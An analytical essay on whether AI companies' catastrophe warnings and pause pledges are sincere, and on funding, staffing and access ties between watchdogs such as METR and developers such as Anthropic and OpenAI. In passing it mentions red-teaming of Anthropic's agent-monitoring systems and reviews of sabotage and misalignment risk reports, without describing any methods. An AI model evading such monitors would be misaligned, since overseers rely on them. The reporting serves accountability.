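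The research group Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought together the public evidence in June. Anthropic had claimed a leap in two abilities, both of which an attacker needs, and Epoch AI looked at them separately. One is finding a flaw in software, and the other is exploiting it, which means working out exactly how to use the flaw to crash a program or take control of it.

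Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of exploitation into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI found their mistake understandable, because several early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

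The evidence on how well Mythos Preview finds software flaws was mixed. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just paid for a huge search, so an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools they already used. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't just "hype", but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

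Anthropic's figures don't settle this. In June it said Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Nobody can tell how much of that was due to the model without knowing what another model would have found for the same money.

So half of the warning held up well and the other half remains unproven. That weakens the usual marketing charge, that companies frighten people with abilities their models don't have. But the warning could still work as marketing in a subtler way, because an accurate warning that a model can break into almost anything also advertises it to anyone who wants to buy a very capable model.

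The announcement also hurt Anthropic, which couldn't sell the model widely while it restricted access. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the announcement prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline for a time. If Anthropic meant the warning purely as publicity, it badly misjudged how the government would react.

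### Promises to pause if everyone else does

In 2026 the three leading American developers all said they could support a slowdown, but not alone:

- **Google DeepMind.** At Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, as quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In July he proposed a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor.
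- **Anthropic.** On 4 June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.
- **OpenAI.** Four days later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Among the company's three main goals, they listed building an automated AI researcher.

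In late July, more than 1,200 employees of these companies and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask it to start a slowdown. Amodei signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Notebookcheck. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

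Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but that isn't quite what the companies describe. Suppose there are two companies, and each ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | Both pause | It races while its rival pauses | Both race | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Sincere conditional pause | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to keep a promise to pause if its rival pauses. A company that makes this promise sincerely must prefer a joint pause even to winning the race. But it will still race as long as its rival does, just as an insincere company would, so outsiders can't yet tell the two apart.

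Anthropic acknowledged that during a pause the incentive to "defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carried on could inherit the lead, and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. It therefore wants a way to verify that others have stopped, and rules for what would start and end a pause. It also repeated its February argument that one company stopping alone would achieve little, and Lawfare, a legal publication, agreed.

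These difficulties are real, but they also let Anthropic help decide when its own condition is met, since it could always find a rival's proof unconvincing. Marcus thinks the company wants people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". His suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment only in February.

Willison (2026) quoted a proposal by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard that Anthropic could adopt by itself. Howard said the company with the best model should let everyone use it, but should not use it for its own frontier research. This would not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing "by definition", as he claimed, because rivals could use the model to overtake its maker. Still, he identified an awkward fact about Anthropic, which was calling for the option to slow down while using its best model to speed up its own research. By May,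 that model and related models were writing more than 80 percent of the company's new code.

The companies have also shown that they can stop alone for a while. Fortune reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training after the summer's incidents. These pauses don't refute the argument about rivals, because a short pause to fix a security problem sets a company back far less than an open-ended halt. But they do show that whether a company can slow down alone depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how much the company would lose, and a company that says it can't could be asked for figures on both.

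### What the companies ask governments for

Lobbying records might show whether the companies push for the slowdown they say they want. The table gives each company's federal lobbying spending for April to June 2026 and some of the subjects it disclosed, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | Spending | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
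| Meta | $5.99 million | Children's safety online, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Google | $3.57 million | Not given |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | Not given |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, military purchasing |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But Meta, which has played down the danger for years, spent about three times as much as Anthropic in the quarter, so companies evidently don't need to warn of catastrophe to get a hearing in Washington.

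The records don't show which side a company took on any of these subjects. "AI safety standards" could mean that a company asked for strict standards or weak ones. The quarter also ended less than four weeks after the June statements, too soon to show whether Anthropic and OpenAI had followed them up.

The companies' positions on particular bills are more revealing. Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, although Hassabis and Altman had signed the extinction statement the year before. This casts some doubt on their sincerity, but a person can fear AI and still think a bill is poorly written. Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53.

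In February 2026, Anthropic also pledged $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). That is more than five times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. A rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on supporters of lighter regulation. A Public First spokesman later said that Anthropic's money could pay only for educating the public about AI policy, according to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted. The article also described the two groups' policy differences as more nuanced than "pro" or "anti" regulation.

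These donations are better evidence than an essay that Anthropic sincerely wants rules, because they cost money and made enemies. They don't refute the charge that Anthropic wants to write the rules itself, since a company with that aim would also pay to elect people who favoured regulation.

Hassabis's plan for an AI watchdog would exempt startups and academic researchers whose models are not at the frontier. According to The Decoder, this sidesteps the usual accusation of regulatory capture, that big companies use rules to hold back small ones. But the AI industry would also fund the watchdog meant to check it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis spent months discussing the plan with officials and rival companies before it became public.

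The question is sharper for open-weight models, because strict rules would protect the public from models that nobody can recall, but also protect companies that charge for access to closed ones. In July, Google and OpenAI joined dozens of others in signing a letter on open models, which left Anthropic isolated, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and called less capable open models "a public good", but he still wanted tighter controls. Google and OpenAI sell closed models too, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain why only Anthropic took this position. A stronger fear of misuse might explain it, but Anthropic would profit from the controls whatever its motive.

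### How a sincere warning can pay

A warning can be sincere and still benefit the company, so evidence for one does not count against the other. The benefit depends on what happens after an executive speaks, whatever the motive for speaking. A terrified executive can attract investors by voicing that fear, because the belief that AI will be powerful enough to end the world is also a belief that it will be powerful enough to make a fortune. Altman made the connection in 2015, when he followed his remark about the end of the world by predicting that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

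Sincere fear can also give a company a reason to grow. If its leaders believe that someone will build dangerous AI whatever they do, they may conclude that careful people should build it first. They can then see every new customer, investor and data centre as making the world safer. Altman and Pachocki similarly think that people will need AI's help to make fast enough progress on alignment, so their answer to the danger includes building more capable AI. They may be right, but their warning hardly interferes with OpenAI's plans.

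People who sincerely want to reduce a risk may still prefer remedies that leave them in business. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the best place to intervene was the supply of computer chips, since nobody can continue the race without huge numbers of them. The companies have mostly talked about standards, verification and international coordination, which would take years to build and let them keep working in the meantime.

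Watchdogs can ask how much a company's preferred remedy would hurt its business, and whether the company would support one that hurt it more, instead of trying to decide whether Amodei or Altman is afraid. Krueger's proposal is a good test because a frontier developer can't endorse a general limit on chips without accepting a limit on its own growth.

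## Money, jobs and access that tie critics to the companies

Watchdogs can ask a company awkward questions only if they are free to publish the answers. They may feel less free if the company funds them, has hired their colleagues or controls what they see. Public records can reveal such ties, but a tie alone doesn't prove that the company has co-opted a watchdog.

If a researcher who has called for a pause takes a job at Anthropic and stops calling for one, her contract and articles document the tie and the change in her position. Showing that the job caused the change would require comparing her with similar researchers who turned such jobs down, or finding company documents like Philip Morris's files on Project Sunrise. AI companies have not had to disclose their files on anything like that scale.

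### Who pays the watchdogs

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, works unusually closely with developers, so its finances matter more than most. It is funded mainly by donations. METR lists its supporters as including the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from people who work at frontier developers. It doesn't appear to need those donations, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*.

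METR accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for using their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, and counts the tokens as payment because they are what the companies sell. Tokens that METR spends on testing a company's own model are hardly a gift, but METR also uses free tokens for its research and engineering, and would otherwise have to buy them.

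Gyges also traces money that may have reached METR indirectly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving supported the organisation that METR split from in 2023, and later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the $10 million was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof.

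Another source of METR's funding is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose scorecard, graded by outside reviewers, ranks Anthropic first. Such ties don't predict the grades very well, though. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and his company xAI got an F. The institute's largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

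METR bans donations from employees of frontier developers, but its funding page lists no ban on donations from investors or former employees. That gap could matter more once Anthropic's shares trade publicly. In his January essay, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Some of that money could go to groups that check Anthropic. AVERI, a think tank that promotes AI audits, already accepts donations from current and former non-executive staff of frontier developers, according to Fortune.

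The companies have also funded safety research directly. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in setting up a fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers, and OpenAI separately offered $10 million in grants. Both programmes funded technical research, not checks on whether companies keep their promises.

Political donations mostly go to people who already agree with the donor. Public First favoured AI safety rules before Anthropic pledged it $20 million, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund Leading the Future, which supports lighter regulation. The money helps these groups reach more people. It could also make Public First reluctant to criticise Anthropic later, but nobody can test that until the two disagree on a bill.

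### People who move between critics and companies

People move in both directions between the companies and their watchdogs. Miles Brundage left OpenAI and later founded AVERI, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also used to work at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy and helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks, then joined Anthropic and led the rewrite that removed its pause commitment.

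Karnofsky says he never expected a company to pause alone, although Anthropic could appear to have won over someone who had wanted to restrain it. He was already married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, before he took the job. Because he has had a tie to Anthropic for as long as he has had views on it, comparing his writing before and after he joined can't show how the job affected his opinions.

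Friendships, as well as jobs, tie watchdogs to the companies. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors. METR could reply that few people understand frontier models without knowing someone who builds them, which explains the ties, but readers still have to take them into account.

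Officials also move to companies. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the MP Chi Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having someone sit out particular decisions. Her letter concerned Clifford's tie to Anthropic and the risk of leaked information, and did not allege that he had changed his views.

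### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's handling of risk, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost his family about 85 percent of its net worth.

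Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promise not to disparage the company. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to forbid or punish criticism about risk. In July, an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that some of the company's severance agreements had included similar promises, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

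These agreements are the clearest case of a tie meant to keep people quiet, because OpenAI put in writing both the silence it wanted and the penalty for refusing. Still, no one can say how much criticism the public missed. Some people who signed may have had nothing critical to say, and Kokotajlo, who did have criticisms, spoke anyway. SB 53 now protects employees who take concerns about catastrophic risk to the authorities, but a former employee who wants to warn a journalist may still need to check whether her agreement allows it.

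### What METR learned inside Anthropic

A watchdog that works from public documents can't count a company's experiments or read its internal forecasts. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. That year, it compared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage by AI models and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). METR conceded that its methods would not work if a developer set out to game the review.

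Access has let watchdogs find faults that nobody could have found from a system card. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported similar results at OpenAI.

METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not "adequately" support its conclusion about the danger of AI doing AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and thought the results were of little use for judging the overall risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

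Anthropic's power over what METR publishes has varied with each agreement. When METR (2026) tested the model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit METR's summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic block publication. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff were getting access similar to an employee's. Six of them received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

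| METR's publication in 2026 | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
| Review of the section on misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes |
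| Assessment of how fast AI is speeding up research, 5 November | Eleven weeks of work with staff and internal data | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

For the November assessment, METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

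The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

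By one of Anthropic's leading indicators, the acceleration came to 1.97 when METR worked it out from the private figures. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The wording mattered because Anthropic's threshold for AI research was also a doubling. The calculated figure was only 1.5 percent below that:

(2 − 1.97) ÷ 2 = 0.015

METR's own estimate, based on scores from a set of benchmarks, had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could say with confidence whether the company was above or below two.

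METR published this criticism after accepting tokens, desks and laptops, so the tie evidently didn't silence it. But METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low, which was the conclusion Anthropic most needed. An evaluator with fewer friends at the company might have judged more harshly, but no such evaluator had seen the same evidence to offer a comparison.

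### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

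The companies redacted much less from an earlier project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject, since a company's methods for speeding up research are worth more to its rivals than most facts about how it supervises its agents.

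Liam Byrne, the British MP who chairs the House of Commons business, innovation, science and trade committee, asked on 27 November for the full METR report, including what Anthropic had removed. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the company broadly agreed with METR's findings and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition before public safety.

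Byrne's second request is a good test of Anthropic's explanation. If the company is worried only that rivals will read the evidence, it should object much less to providing a confidential copy than to publishing, though the copy could still leak.

A METR staff member had anticipated this difficulty in September. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so researchers need to see one another's evidence to work out which methods are good. On this view, a trustworthy evaluator that keeps its evidence secret can reassure the public about one company but doesn't help others evaluate the next one.

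Critics can also change their minds about a company because of what it discloses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports and "was wrong", because the company was revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. A study that counted every softened opinion as co-optation would include his, even though he gave a reason that readers can check in the reports.

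### The California ballot measures

The nonprofit Common Sense Media is a more plausible case of co-optation, though it campaigns on children and technology rather than catastrophic risk. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill it had sponsored to protect children who use AI chatbots. The next month its founder, Jim Steyer, proposed a ballot measure to enact the protections, and OpenAI proposed a competing one.

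In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI agreed on a measure called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Several advocacy groups objected that it would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age checks. After meeting with opponents in February, the two put the measure on hold and turned to the state legislature instead. A new Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition supported the effort. OpenAI, which pledged $10 million, was the coalition's only funder as of April.

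The San Francisco Standard reported that early emails inviting child safety groups to support the measure did not mention OpenAI. When the coalition asked some of the same groups in March to endorse its priorities, several again didn't know how involved the company was. At least two withdrew after they found out. The newspaper described the priorities as vague and hardly controversial, so the groups that withdrew seem to have objected mainly to the hidden sponsor.

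The record shows that Common Sense Media had a tie to OpenAI and went from rival to partner, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI's money caused the change. Common Sense Media had been working with OpenAI since January 2024, and that hadn't stopped it from sponsoring the bill or proposing its own measure. It may also have feared an expensive campaign in which voters, faced with two similar measures, rejected both. OpenAI gave up its own measure too. Comparing the two original measures with the joint one, clause by clause, would show who conceded more.

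The ballot deal started a quarrel among child safety groups. Philip Morris had hoped its offers would do the same among anti-smoking groups, but there is no evidence that OpenAI intended to cause a quarrel.

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. They included the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project and Encode. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists and congressional offices his group had talked to about the company's restructuring plan.

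Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding the groups and whether they were working with a competitor. Encode and the Midas Project both said Musk did not fund them.

Asking who pays a critic is fair, and people ask the same about METR. But OpenAI could have asked for financial records alone. Demanding messages about SB 53, then before the legislature, went well beyond what it needed to trace Musk's money. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that the demand "doesn't seem great".

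The subpoenas didn't visibly silence the people who described them. The Midas Project went on to accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety promises in 2026, and Calvin sided with it over GPT-5.3-Codex. But a legal demand takes up time and money that a small nonprofit can barely spare. Other groups may have seen this and decided to write about a different company, and they would have no reason to announce it.

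The conflict is also evidence that OpenAI had not co-opted these critics, despite its warnings about AI. They could still criticize it freely, but they had to rely on published documents. METR saw far more but could publish only part of the evidence. The public is better off hearing from both kinds of watchdog than from only one.

### Safeguards for independence

METR's most useful new protection is its right to reveal that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can then give less weight to a conclusion whose support they can't see. Anthropic still decides what to remove, so a neutral person who can read the full text could settle disputes over whether a passage is a trade secret or merely embarrassing.

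Limits on funding could be broader. Safety groups might lose many of their largest donors under a ban on money from people who own shares in AI companies, but the groups could at least publish those donors' holdings. They could also publish the value of the free tokens they receive.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, which makes operational independence difficult. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator, has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. This is a more direct commercial interest than any Gyges found at METR.

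Using several evaluators would make it easier to notice if one had become too friendly with the company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If two teams examined the same evidence separately and published their conclusions before comparing them, readers could see whether the team with closer ties was more lenient.

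Anthropic could still end METR's access, which Gyges considers a reason for METR to stay on good terms with the company. A contract could help by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and requiring Anthropic to explain any early termination publicly. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 go further, because large developers won't be able to refuse them.
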